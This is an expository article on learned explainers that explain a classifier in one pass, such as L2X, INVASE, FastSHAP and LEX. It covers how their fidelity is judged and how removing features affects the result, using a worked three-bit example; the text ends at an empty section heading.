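# Learned explainers: models trained to explain a classifier in one pass, and how their fidelity is judged

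## What a learned explainer is and how one is trained

A learned explainer is a neural network trained to explain the outputs of another model, usually a classifier. A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, a patient's record or a piece of text, and returns a probability for each of several classes. The parts of the input (pixels, laboratory values, words) are its features. A modern classifier computes its output from millions of learned numbers that nobody can read as reasons, so researchers often treat it as a black-box model. They feed in inputs, record outputs, and try to work out from these alone which features mattered. A learned explainer estimates this for any new input in one forward pass, meaning a single run of the input through the network.

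Suppose a classifier labels a film review "positive", and the review calls the film captivating, mentions that the story takes place in Baltimore and complains about the length. An attribution gives every word a score, high for "captivating", near zero for "Baltimore" and perhaps below zero for the complaint. A selection is coarser because it only keeps or drops each word. Researchers write it as a mask, with a one for each kept word and a zero for each dropped word. Keeping only the highest-scoring words turns an attribution into a selection. In *Learning to Explain*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) trained an explainer called L2X to pick ten key words from each review in a collection where reviews averaged 231 words.

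Whether they are the right ten depends on what "mattered" means. Fidelity is the general term for how well an explanation reflects what determines the black box's output, and each method defines it precisely in its own way.

### The cost of explaining one input at a time

Many popular explanation methods start afresh with every input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced one of them, LIME. To explain how a classifier labels a review, LIME makes thousands of copies of the review with random words missing and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a small linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution. For images, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words. LIME repeats this process for each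 new input. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining one prediction from Google's Inception image network took around ten minutes. Hardware is much faster now, but each explanation still requires thousands of model calls.

Kernel SHAP keeps the regression but changes the weights on the copies. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) derived weights that make the coefficients equal Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for sharing credit among players. Calculating these values exactly requires the model's output for every subset of the features, and *d* features have 2<sup>*d*</sup> subsets. For a 231-word review that number has 70 digits, so in practice Kernel SHAP uses a sample of subsets. In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan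 and colleagues (2021) found that on news, census and bankruptcy data, Kernel SHAP still needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations per input to get as close to the true Shapley values as their learned explainer did in one pass.

Gradient maps take less computation, because one backward run through the network yields the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel. Each derivative shows how much a tiny change in that pixel would move the score. However, the method needs access to the network's internals, and nothing in the procedure optimises fidelity. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) cites two earlier findings that cast doubt on these maps. Hooker and colleagues found that importance estimates from many gradient methods were often no better than a random ranking, and Adebayo and colleagues found that networks with random parameters still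 yield acceptable-looking maps.

A learned explainer does most of its computation in advance. Its designers train it once on many inputs, using an objective that measures fidelity, and each later explanation then takes little computation. Researchers call this amortization and the networks amortized explainers. The approach can work because similar inputs often have similar explanations, as Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) note in *Stochastic Amortization*, so what the network learns from one input carries over to others like it.

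How many predictions a learned explainer must explain before it saves time overall depends on the method it replaces. The image explainer in *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) takes 0.016 seconds per image, excluding training, while a rival that optimises a separate map for each image takes 13.6 seconds. Chen and colleagues included training time when they tested L2X on synthetic data, and it was still much faster than LIME and Kernel SHAP at explaining 10,000 inputs. For someone with only fifty predictions to explain, a slower method that handles each input separately is probably better. Each new black-box model also requires training a new explainer.

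A learned explainer can also be less accurate, since one network has to explain every input. *Efficient XAI Techniques*, a survey by Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2023), compares methods on census data. SHAP with 4,000 sampled permutations took about one second per input and had an error of 0.002. A learned explainer took 0.00015 seconds and had an error of 0.007.

### A three-bit example

The methods are easier to compare on an example small enough to compute by hand. The input has three features, *a*, *b* and *c*, each a fair coin flip with value 0 or 1. If *c* = 1, the label equals *a* with probability 0.9. If *c* = 0, the label equals *b* with probability 0.9. Suppose the black-box model has learned these probabilities exactly.

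| *a* | *b* | *c* | Feature the label follows | Probability of label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | *b* | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | *a* | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | *b* | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | *a* | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | *b* | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | *a* | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | *b* | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | *a* | 0.9 |

Feature *c* is a control-flow feature, meaning it controls which other feature determines the output. Alone, it carries no information about the label, but nobody could predict the label well without it. Jethani and colleagues give a medical example. If a patient with chest pain has an abnormal level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, cardiac imaging is the test to look at. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative.

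Many of the objectives for training explainers come from information theory, and three of its quantities recur. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. Over the whole table the label is 1 half the time, so its entropy is 1 bit. Once all three features are known, the label still goes the unlikely way one time in ten, and the entropy that remains is

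$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits.}$$

Mutual information is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The mutual information between the three features together and the label is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how badly one set of probabilities, *q*, stands in for another, *p*. It is the average of log<sub>2</sub>(*p*/*q*) over outcomes that follow *p*, and it equals zero only when the two agree. If the model's output is 0.9 for label 1 and a predictor offers 0.5 instead, the divergence is

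$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.53 \text{ bits.}$$

The result matches the mutual information because mutual information is the average divergence between the output for each input and the average output, and every row in this table diverges from 0.5 by the same amount.

### What it means to remove a feature

A method can test whether a feature mattered by removing it and recording what changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) counts 26 methods that do this, including LIME and SHAP. Most classifiers accept only complete inputs, so a method has to replace the removed feature with something, and the choice of replacement can reverse the conclusion.

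The model returns 0.9 for the input *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 1. If we remove *b* and *c* and fill the gaps with zeros, the model runs on (1, 0, 0) and returns 0.1, which makes *a* = 1 look like a reason against label 1. Filling the gaps with ones returns 0.9. Filling them with the mean values gives (1, 0.5, 0.5), an input that never occurs and isn't in the table, so the output would depend on how the model happens to handle fractions. The remaining option is to average the model's output over the values that *b* and *c* could plausibly have had. The four combinations give 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, and their average, 0.7, is the correct probability of label 1 for someone who knows only that *a* = 1.

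Similar choices exist for images. A method can paint the removed region black or grey, blur it, or have a generative model fill it in. Covert and colleagues point out that blurring hides fine detail but leaves large shapes such as mountains in place.

Averaging can also be conditional or marginal. Conditional averaging draws the hidden values from cases that match the visible ones, while marginal averaging draws them from the whole dataset, regardless of the visible ones. The two give the same result for three independent coin flips but not for a medical record, where marginal averaging will sometimes assign an age of eighty to a pregnant woman. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using the conditional average, but then assume that features are independent to make the calculation manageable, so they end up computing the marginal average.

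Like the impossible patient, a partly blanked photograph is an off-distribution input. It is unlike anything in the classifier's training data, so nothing in training constrains the output for it. If the probability of "dog" falls when a grey square covers the dog's head, part of the fall may come from the missing head and part from a reaction to the grey square, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

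One solution is a mask token, a special value outside the range of real data that marks a feature as absent. It helps only if the network that receives it has trained on inputs with missing features. An ordinary classifier treats a zero as a normal pixel value, but a network trained on many randomly blanked images can treat it as "unknown".

### The parts of a learned explainer

Most learned explainers that produce selections share an anatomy. In one step of training on film reviews, the explainer receives a review and outputs a probability of keeping each word. From these probabilities the procedure draws a mask, and the mask hides the other words. The masked review then goes to a second model, which outputs a probability for "positive". A loss compares this probability with a target, and the training algorithm adjusts the explainer to reduce the loss. Jethani and colleagues write the objective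 to maximise as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log q_{\text{pred}}\big(y \mid m(x,s)\big) - \lambda R(s)\right],$$

where *x* is the input, *y* the target label, *s* the mask, and *m*(*x*, *s*) the masked input. The first term rewards masks from which the second model can recover the label. The term *R*(*s*) charges for the number of features kept, at a price λ. Without a charge or a fixed limit, the explainer could keep every word, which would be perfectly faithful and useless.

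The second model can be the black-box model itself. Schinagl and colleagues train this way, holding the image classifier fixed while the explainer learns which regions change the output fastest when covered or uncovered. This ties the explanation directly to the classifier, but the classifier again receives off-distribution inputs. An explainer that masks single pixels could score well by finding fine-grained patterns that happen to disrupt the classifier's output. Schinagl and colleagues guard against this by masking whole grid cells of randomly varying size and position, but they acknowledge that results still depend on what fills the masked cells.

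### Three training designs

The other designs avoid running the black-box model on masked inputs while the explainer trains. They differ mainly in where the training signal comes from.

In joint training, as in L2X, the second model is a new network, the predictor, which learns alongside the explainer to recover the classifier's output from the features the explainer keeps. Masked inputs are within the predictor's training distribution, and it needs to do well only on the masks the explainer produces, a tiny fraction of all possible masks. But training on only those masks lets the two networks adapt to each other, so the choice of features can encode the output regardless of what those features contain.

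Regression onto precomputed importances does not use the predictor. A slow method first explains a set of training inputs, and the explainer then learns to reproduce its scores. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) does this for text classification. A sampling method computes Shapley values for the training texts, and a network built on the language model BERT learns to output those values under a squared-error loss. A single linear layer turns the encoding of each word into its score. CXPlain, which learns the effect of removing each feature, belongs to the same family. The explainer also learns any errors in the slow method's scores. If those scores come from filling gaps with zeros, the explainer will reproduce the misleading 0.1 of the three-bit example.

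Covert and colleagues showed that an explainer can be trained by regression on noisy scores that are quick to compute, provided that they are unbiased. This avoids running the slow method thousands of times to produce training targets. Suppose a word's true score is 0.3 and a rough estimate comes out as 0.1 or 0.5 with equal chance. Predicting 0.3 gives the smallest average squared error, so a network trained on enough such estimates approaches the true score even though no individual target was right. Noise slows training, but bias is worse because if the estimates are too high on average, the network learns the wrong score however many examples it sees.

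*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) extends the idea beyond classifiers to a model that reasons in text about images. A small estimator learns to predict how much removing random sets of image regions changes the model's confidence, then supplies attributions while the model is still producing its answer.

A surrogate is a predictor trained on inputs with randomly chosen masks. Its training is finished before the explainer starts to learn from it. For FastSHAP, Jethani and colleagues train the surrogate to minimise the KL divergence between the black-box model's output on the full input and the surrogate's output on the masked input. The best possible surrogate then returns exactly the black-box model's average output, conditional on the unmasked features.

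The three-bit example shows why. With *b* and *c* masked and *a* = 1, the surrogate repeatedly receives the same masked input, while the target is 0.1 a quarter of the time and 0.9 the rest. It has to give the same output each time, and the output with the lowest average divergence is the mean target, 0.7. The surrogate therefore averages over plausible values with a single evaluation per subset.

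Because the masks are random and independent of any explainer, a surrogate cannot adapt to the explainer it will be used to train. Its task is much harder than a jointly trained predictor's, because it must handle any subset of the features. There are only eight subsets of three features, but astronomically many for an image. The guarantee about the conditional average holds only for a perfect surrogate, so when a real one is wrong about a subset, the explainer learns from the wrong output.

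FastSHAP trains its explainer with a loss that compares the sum of the scores for a random subset of features with the change in the surrogate's output when those features are revealed, so it needs no precomputed Shapley values. The same loss works with other ways of removing features. *GRAIL* (2026) uses it to train a fast version of a slow attribution method for time series that fills in removed values with a generative model. The network's architecture mattered in GRAIL, where the explainer returned only an average until the designers added an input that marks the position in time.

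### Explaining the model or explaining the data

The target *y* in the objective can be either the black-box model's output or the true label from the dataset. When it is the model's output, the explainer learns which features let someone recover that output. Training on the true label instead teaches it which features are informative about the true label, and doesn't require the black-box model at all. The two are easy to confuse because the mathematics is the same.

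An explanation of the model and an explanation of the data differ when the model is imperfect. For example, if a classifier for the three-bit data never learned to use *c*, its best strategy is to output 0.9 when *a* and *b* are both 1, 0.1 when both are 0, and 0.5 when they differ. An explanation of this model should give *c* no credit, but an explanation of the data should give it some, because *c* helps determine the label. For the classifier in the table, the two explanations are the same because its probabilities are exactly right.

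The method of removing features raises the same issue. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index. Shapley values with marginal averaging gave body mass index no credit, since the model never receives it. Conditional averaging gave it credit because it correlates with features that the model uses.

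Chen and colleagues argue that neither answer is wrong and that the choice between them should depend on the purpose. They tested this on two problems. For loan applications, they ranked each applicant's features by attribution and set them to average values one at a time. Following the marginal ranking lowered the model's predicted risk of default far more than following the conditional one, so the marginal ranking would be more useful to a rejected applicant who wants to know what to change. For gene expression in leukaemia patients, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 because it spread credit to correlated genes that a sparse model had left out.

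A surrogate trained on a model's outputs has the model as its target, but it removes features by conditional averaging, so correlations in the data still affect the explanations. Jethani and colleagues acknowledge that FastSHAP's default explanations reflect the information a feature carries about the output, not whether the model's formula uses the feature. That may be an advantage for a scientist looking for genes, but a rejected loan applicant could get a list that ranks first a feature the bank's model never uses.

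## Selecting the most informative features: L2X and INVASE

In L2X, the user chooses a number *k*, and for each input the explainer picks the *k* features that together give the most information about the black-box model's output. INVASE, which followed in 2019, has almost the same aim but lets the number of features vary between inputs.

### Information in a subset of features

Let *x* be an input, *Y* a label drawn from the probabilities that the model returns for *x*, and *x<sub>S</sub>* the values of the features in a subset *S*. In L2X, Chen and colleagues look for the explainer that maximises the mutual information

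$$I(X_S;Y)\quad\text{with } |S|=k,$$

where the explainer may choose a different subset for every input. The three-bit example shows what this quantity rewards. Suppose for now that the subset has to be the same for all inputs.

| Features kept | Information about the label (bits) |
|---|---|
| *c* | 0 |
| *a* | 0.12 |
| *a* and *c* | 0.27 |
| *a* and *b* | 0.27 |
| *a*, *b* and *c* | 0.53 |

Knowing *a* moves the probability of label 1 from 0.5 to either 0.7 or 0.3, which reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.88. Knowing only *c* doesn't change the probability, so a method that rates features one at a time would discard *c*. But once *a* is known, *c* adds 0.15 bits of information, because it determines whether *a* matters for this input. Once both *a* and *b* are known, *c* adds 0.27 bits, half of the total information the features give about the label. *a* and *b* together also give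 0.27 bits without *c*, because they agree half the time, and then the output is the same whatever *c* is.

With *k* = 2, an explainer that chooses the subset separately for each input can keep *c* and *a* when *c* = 1, and *c* and *b* when *c* = 0. These two values determine whether the output is 0.9 or 0.1, so they carry 0.53 bits of information, as much as all three features and twice as much as the best fixed pair.

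### Theorem 1 and the length of a message

Which subset should the explainer choose for a given input? Theorem 1 of the L2X paper gives the answer:

$$S^*(x)=\arg\min_{S}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(Y\mid x_S)}\ \Big|\ x\right].$$

The formula comes from coding theory, where an efficient code gives an outcome of probability *p* a message of log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) bits, so likely outcomes get short messages. If labels are drawn from the model's output distribution for the full input but encoded with a codebook based only on the kept features, the best subset is the one that makes the average message shortest.

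Take the input *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 1, for which the model returns 0.9, and let *k* = 1. Someone who knows only that *a* = 1 gives label 1 a probability of 0.7, and the average message takes

$$0.9\log_2\frac{1}{0.7}+0.1\log_2\frac{1}{0.3}\approx 0.64\text{ bits.}$$

Keeping only *c* gives a message of 1 bit. Keeping only *b* gives 1.61 bits, which is worse than keeping no features, because *b* = 0 suggests the wrong label. So by the theorem, the best single feature is *a*. With *k* = 2, the best pair is *a* and *c*, for which the message takes 0.47 bits, while both other pairs take 1 bit.

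No codebook can average fewer than 0.47 bits here, because that is the entropy of the model's output. Any excess is the KL divergence between the output for the full input and the output given the kept features. Maximising information in L2X's sense is therefore equivalent to minimising this divergence, which is the objective INVASE starts from.

### From the objective to a trainable network

For a real model nobody knows *P*(*Y* | *x<sub>S</sub>*), the correct output for someone who has only the kept features. L2X trains a predictor *Q* to estimate it, and relies on the inequality

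$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(Y\mid x_S)\right]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log Q(Y\mid x_S)\right].$$

The gap between the two sides is the KL divergence between *P* and *Q*, so it is zero only when the predictor is exactly right. Suppose the explainer always keeps *a*, and an overconfident predictor outputs 0.9 after *a* = 1 and 0.1 after *a* = 0, where 0.7 and 0.3 would be correct. The right-hand side is then −0.10 bits, while the mutual information is 0.12 bits. Because a bad predictor can only make the right-hand side too low, training can raise it by improving the explainer and the predictor together, without exceeding the mutual information. Such a substitute is called a variational lower bound.

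Strictly, every subset of features needs its own predictor, but a 400-word review has about 2.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> subsets of ten words. L2X instead uses a single network for all subsets and sets every feature outside the subset to zero. For text, it zeroes the vector representing each excluded word.

The draw of the subset causes another difficulty. Gradient training depends on how a tiny change in the explainer's weights would alter the loss. But a subset either contains a feature or doesn't, so a tiny change usually alters nothing and now and then swaps a whole feature. L2X gets round this with the Gumbel-softmax trick, which replaces the hard draw with a soft one. The explainer supplies a probability *p<sub>i</sub>* for each feature. The procedure then draws a number *u<sub>i</sub>* uniformly between 0 and 1, turns it into noise *G<sub>i</sub>* = −log(−log *u<sub>i</sub>*), and computes

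$$C_i=\frac{\exp\{(\log p_i+G_i)/\tau\}}{\sum_j\exp\{(\log p_j+G_j)/\tau\}}.$$

Feature *i* has the largest sum log *p<sub>i</sub>* + *G<sub>i</sub>* with probability exactly *p<sub>i</sub>*. The temperature τ controls how close the result is to selecting only the feature with the largest sum. If the explainer gives *a*, *b* and *c* probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the noise values are 0.2, 1.4 and −0.3, the result at τ = 1 is (0.36, 0.60, 0.04), a mixture of all three. At τ = 0.1, the value Chen and colleagues use, it is (0.006, 0.994, 0.000), which is nearly a clean choice of *b* but still changes smoothly with the explainer's weights.

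One such vector selects roughly one feature. To select *k* features, L2X draws *k* vectors independently and takes each feature's largest entry across the vectors to form a soft mask *V*. Two draws can select the same feature, so a training mask may contain fewer than *k* features. With the probabilities above and *k* = 2, this would happen 46% of the time. Chen and colleagues accept the approximation because it is easy to make smooth.

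Put together, L2X maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{X,\zeta}\left[\sum_{y}P_m(y\mid X)\,\log g_\alpha\big(V(\theta,\zeta)\odot X,\ y\big)\right],$$

where *P<sub>m</sub>* is the black-box model, *g* the predictor with weights α, θ the explainer's weights, ζ the noise, and ⊙ multiplication entry by entry. The noise does not depend on either set of weights, so ordinary gradient steps can train both networks at once. After training, the explainer works without noise, and the *k* features to which it gives the largest weights are the explanation.

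### How well L2X did

Chen and colleagues first tested L2X on four synthetic data sets in which the relevant features are known. Each input has ten features, nearly all drawn from a standard normal distribution. In the first set, the label depends on the product of two features, neither of which is informative alone. In the second ("orange skin"), it depends on the sum of four squares, and in the third, on the sum of four different functions, one for each relevant feature. In the fourth, the first feature determines which of two groups of four features the label depends on, much like *c* in the three-bit example. For each set, the researchers trained a neural network as the black box, explained it with L2X and five other methods, and recorded the median rank each method gave the relevant features across 10,000 inputs.

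L2X beat LIME, Kernel SHAP and three gradient-based methods on the third and fourth sets. On the product set, it tied for first with Kernel SHAP and the gradient-based method DeepLIFT. On the orange skin set, every method was close to optimal. Chen and colleagues helped L2X somewhat by setting *k* to the true number of relevant features, which a user would rarely know.

The median rank can also hide an error on the switching data, where the relevant features are the switch and the four features it selects. An explainer that ranks those four first and the switch last gives the five relevant features ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The median is 3, the best possible score, even though the explainer has missed the feature that determines which others are relevant.

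For real text, Chen and colleagues explained a convolutional network that classifies film reviews with 90% accuracy. They gave the classifier only the ten selected words, with padding in place of the rest, and it assigned the same class as it had to the whole review 90.8% of the time, a measure they call post-hoc accuracy. They also showed crowd workers the ten words from each of 500 reviews, and the workers' guesses at the sentiment matched the classifier's output 84.4% of the time. In an earlier study, people classified whole reviews with 83.3% accuracy.

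A second classifier processed reviews sentence by sentence, and L2X picked one sentence from each review, which had about eleven on average. Post-hoc accuracy was 0.849 according to the paper's table and 84.4% according to its text, and human accuracy was 77.4%. On images of handwritten 3s and 8s, divided into 49 patches, the classifier gave its original answer 95.8% of the time when given only the four patches L2X chose.

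These figures are high, but for the review and digit tasks the paper reports them only for L2X, so they don't show how much better it is than LIME or than ten words picked at random. The human test is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone can guess that a review containing "captivating" is positive without learning anything about the classifier. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes the key words convey an attitude towards the film, and they take the agreement between people and classifier as partial support for that assumption.

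### INVASE and the number of features

A fixed *k* is awkward when inputs differ in how many features matter. Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, in *INVASE*, a paper for the ICLR conference of 2019, made the number part of what the explainer learns. The fullest account is a chapter of Yoon's dissertation, *End-to-End Machine Learning Frameworks for Medicine* (2020). The ideal explanation there is the smallest set of features that leaves the distribution of the label unchanged. Since few real inputs allow an exact match with a small set, INVASE minimises a compromise:

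$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(Y\mid x)\,\big\|\,P(Y\mid x_S)\big)+\lambda\,|S|\Big].$$

The second term, an L0 penalty, adds λ for each feature kept. For the input *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 1, keeping no features gives a divergence of 0.53 bits and no penalty. Keeping *a* alone reduces the divergence to 0.17 bits, for a total of 0.17 + λ. Keeping *a* and *c* removes the divergence, for a total of 2λ. The best choice is therefore *a* and *c* if λ is below 0.17 bits, *a* alone if it is between 0.17 and 0.36, and nothing if it is higher. The user chooses λ instead of *k*, but its effect on the number of features is hard to foresee.

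The selection itself is a series of independent coin flips. For each feature the explainer outputs a probability of keeping it, and the procedure flips a coin with that probability. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, had already trained a selector together with a classifier in this way, for text. Their "rationales" are extracts from a document that should be short and should still lead to nearly the same prediction. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) writes their penalty as

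$$\lambda_1\max\left(0,\frac{|z|}{L}-d\right)+\lambda_2\sum_t\frac{|z_t-z_{t-1}|}{L-1},$$

where *z* is the mask and *L* the number of words. The first part charges only for words beyond a target share *d*. The second counts the switches between kept and dropped words, so it favours whole phrases over scattered words. According to the survey *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022), the method performed about as well as a classifier with the full text while keeping, in most cases, at most 30% of it.

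Coin flips raise the same difficulty for gradients as L2X's subsets do. INVASE leaves the draw hard and uses a score-function gradient, a technique from reinforcement learning:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat{\ell}(x,s)+\lambda|s|\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x,s)\Big].$$

Here *s* is the mask, π<sub>θ</sub>(*x*, *s*) is the probability that the explainer's coin flips produce it, and ℓ̂ is the loss. Suppose the explainer gives three features probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5, and the flips keep the first and third. That mask had a probability of 0.8 × (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.32. The update makes the mask less probable if it led to a high loss and more probable if the loss was low. No gradient has to pass backwards through the coin flips, so the penalty can be a count of the selected features.

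The updates are noisy because each one relies on a few random masks. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* describes the same problem with the text method, whose space of possible rationales is too large to explore efficiently. INVASE reduces the noise with a third network, the baseline, which makes a prediction from all the features. The loss ℓ̂ is the predictor's loss minus the baseline's, so a mask is no longer penalized when the input is hard for any network. The baseline's loss is the same for every mask, so subtracting it does not change the average gradient.

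### What INVASE found

Yoon compared INVASE with L2X and other methods on six synthetic data sets, each with 10,000 training and 10,000 test inputs. In the first three, the same features are relevant for every input. In the last three, the sign of feature 11 decides which of two rules produces the label, and in sets 4 and 5 the two rules need different numbers of features. The table gives the percentage of relevant features that each method found and, after the slash, the percentage of its selected features that were irrelevant.

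| Data set | INVASE, 11 features | L2X, 11 features | INVASE, 100 features | L2X, 100 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 6.1 / 93.9 |
| 2 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 81.4 / 18.6 |
| 3 | 92.0 / 0 | 69.4 / 30.6 | 100 / 0 | 57.7 / 42.3 |
| 4 | 99.8 / 10.3 | 79.5 / 21.8 | 66.3 / 40.5 | 48.5 / 46.4 |
| 5 | 84.8 / 1.1 | 74.8 / 26.3 | 73.2 / 23.7 | 35.4 / 60.8 |
| 6 | 90.1 / 7.4 | 83.3 / 16.7 | 90.5 / 15.4 | 66.3 / 33.7 |

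The fixed *k* partly explains why L2X did worse than INVASE. In set 4, some inputs have three relevant features and others have five. With *k* = 3, L2X found only 57% of the relevant features in the second group. Raising *k* to 5 increased this to 85%, but then 46% of the features it selected in the first group were irrelevant. At least 40% had to be, since only three of the five could be relevant. INVASE found practically all the relevant features in both groups. Its advantage on sets 1 to 3 must have other causes, because the number of relevant features doesn't vary there. The same is true of its advantage with 100 features, where the number varies no more than it does with 11. INVASE was not the best method in every test. On set 3 with 11 features, LIME found 98% of the relevant features and a simple ranking from an ensemble of decision trees found all of them.

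For real patients, there is no known list of relevant features to compare with, so Yoon trained new classifiers on the selected features and measured how well they predicted deaths using the AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor. For death within three years among 40,409 people with heart failure, it was 0.722 with INVASE's selection, 0.720 with all features and 0.609 with L2X's selection. For death from prostate cancer within ten years, in a data set of 38,001 people, it was 0.673, 0.657 and 0.583, respectively.

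The gains over using every feature are small, and they are an odd measure of an explanation. On synthetic set 4 with 100 features, a classifier scored 0.787 with INVASE's selection and 0.774 with exactly the features that are relevant somewhere in the data. The other features are pure noise, so INVASE's selection cannot contain more information about the label than the relevant features do. It can only make learning easier, and one way is for the explainer, which receives the whole input, to do part of the classification before passing on its selection.

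Two later methods also do without a fixed *k* in training. In *An Additive Instance-wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) train an explainer that scores every feature for every class at once. Like LIME, it learns from the black-box model's outputs on inputs with features missing, but one network explains all inputs, and a second network learns which masks to try. They train the second network with L2X's lower bound to favour masks that preserve the original prediction. The black box still has to classify inputs full of zeros, so the problems with off-distribution inputs remain. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) selects features one at a time. At each step, a small network outputs probabilities for the next feature, a prediction, and the probability of stopping.

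### When the score really is information

Both methods are described as selecting the features that carry the most information. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert and colleagues worked out when this description is correct. The method must remove features by conditional averaging, so that the predictor's output is the true conditional distribution given the kept features. L2X's objective then equals, up to a constant, the information that the kept features carry about the model's output. Interpreting it as information about the true label also requires assuming that the black-box model is optimal.

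A perfect surrogate would satisfy the first condition, but Covert and colleagues warn that a jointly trained predictor, as in L2X and INVASE, may not satisfy it because its masks depend on the input.

The three-bit example shows how far off it can be. Let *k* = 1, and suppose the explainer keeps *a* when *c* = 1 and *b* when *c* = 0. Someone who knows only that *a* = 1, and not how the explainer chose it, should give label 1 a probability of 0.7. Messages then take 0.64 bits on average, 0.36 fewer than the 1 bit needed without any features. A jointly trained predictor receives *a* only when *c* = 1, and in those cases the label matches *a* nine times out of ten, so it learns to give label 1 a probability of 0.9 when *a* = 1. The messages shrink to 0.47 bits and the objective rises to 0.53. That is the most the full input could achieve, and the predictor reaches it from a single feature, although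 none of the explanations include *c*.

The lower bound still holds here, since a kept value does carry 0.53 bits for someone who knows the explainer's rule. But this is no longer the quantity in Theorem 1, whose proof treats *P*(*Y* | *x<sub>S</sub>*) as the same function for every explainer. In joint training, the function changes as the explainer changes. INVASE's penalty stops working as intended for the same reason. With correct conditional probabilities, *c* is worth keeping under any penalty below 0.17 bits, but with a jointly trained predictor it adds nothing to the feature already kept, so it isn't worth keeping under any penalty.

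Jethani and colleagues proved in general that explanations score better under the joint objective when they leave out control-flow features. They also trained L2X to explain handwritten digits using one pixel per image, and its predictor still reached 96% accuracy.

Yoon had already seen the effect. In set 5, INVASE almost never selected feature 11, the switch, for one of the two groups. It found 69% of that group's relevant features, close to the two-thirds it would find by always missing the switch. Yoon's explanation is that the two rules in this set share no features, so the predictor can tell from the selection which rule applies. INVASE makes this easy because the predictor receives the mask as an input. Yoon concludes that the selector uses feature 11 but doesn't need to select it. That is a fair account of the networks, but a user who receives only the selection would never learn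 that feature 11 matters.

### The same objectives as likelihoods

Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability as statistical inference*, offer a description of these methods that doesn't depend on the information reading. They treat explainer and predictor as one statistical model, called LEX, which draws a mask and then makes a prediction from the masked input. Its probability for a label is an average over masks:

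$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{z}p(y\mid x,z)\,p(z\mid x).$$

The usual way to fit such a model is to maximise its likelihood, the probability it gives to the observed labels (or, when explaining a black box, to the black box's outputs). Apart from their penalties, the objectives of L2X, INVASE and the text rationales are lower bounds on this likelihood. They average the logarithm of the prediction over masks, whereas the likelihood takes the logarithm of the average prediction. If two masks are equally probable and lead to predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 for the correct label, the likelihood term is log<sub>2</sub> 0.5 = −1, but the methods' objective is −1.74. These objectives therefore give a lower score than the likelihood does to an explainer that splits its probability between a good mask and a bad one.

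This account is weaker than the information reading, but it is always true. A high likelihood means that the explainer and predictor together predict well, but not necessarily that anyone else could do so from the kept features. In the three-bit example, the explainer that hides *c* has the highest possible likelihood.

The way LEX fills the gaps does change the result. Senetaire and colleagues draw random plausible values for the dropped features and average the predictions. If the explainer keeps *a* and the procedure draws *b* and *c*, the predictor receives three ordinary bits, with nothing to mark which one is real. It therefore can't infer the true *c* from the choice of *a*, so *c* can improve the prediction only if the explainer keeps it.

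They tested this on three data sets modelled on the switching ones above. In the set where every input has five relevant features, random filling led to better features being selected than filling with zeros once the number of selected features came close to five, and it also beat a surrogate trained with zeros. In the other two sets, its advantage was less consistent. They also varied the constant that marks a missing feature from −10 to 9. Selection and accuracy both fell sharply when the constant was below −1 or above 1. This suggests that mask tokens from outside the data's range are a poor choice, at least for small networks and numerical features.

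Results on images were mixed. In one test, each picture showed a handwritten digit and a piece of clothing side by side in random order. The label was the digit, so any pixel selected from the clothing was a mistake. When the explainer could keep about a tenth of the pixels, random filling led to fewer mistakes than filling with zeros or using the surrogate. On photographs of faces, where the task was to detect a smile and the correct region was the mouth, random filling did about as well as filling with a constant.

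## Adding a demand for brevity: information-bottleneck explainers

L2X and INVASE keep explanations short by limiting the number of features. The information bottleneck instead limits how many bits an explanation reveals about the input. VIBI, a learned explainer published in 2021, adds such a limit to L2X's objective.

### The information bottleneck principle

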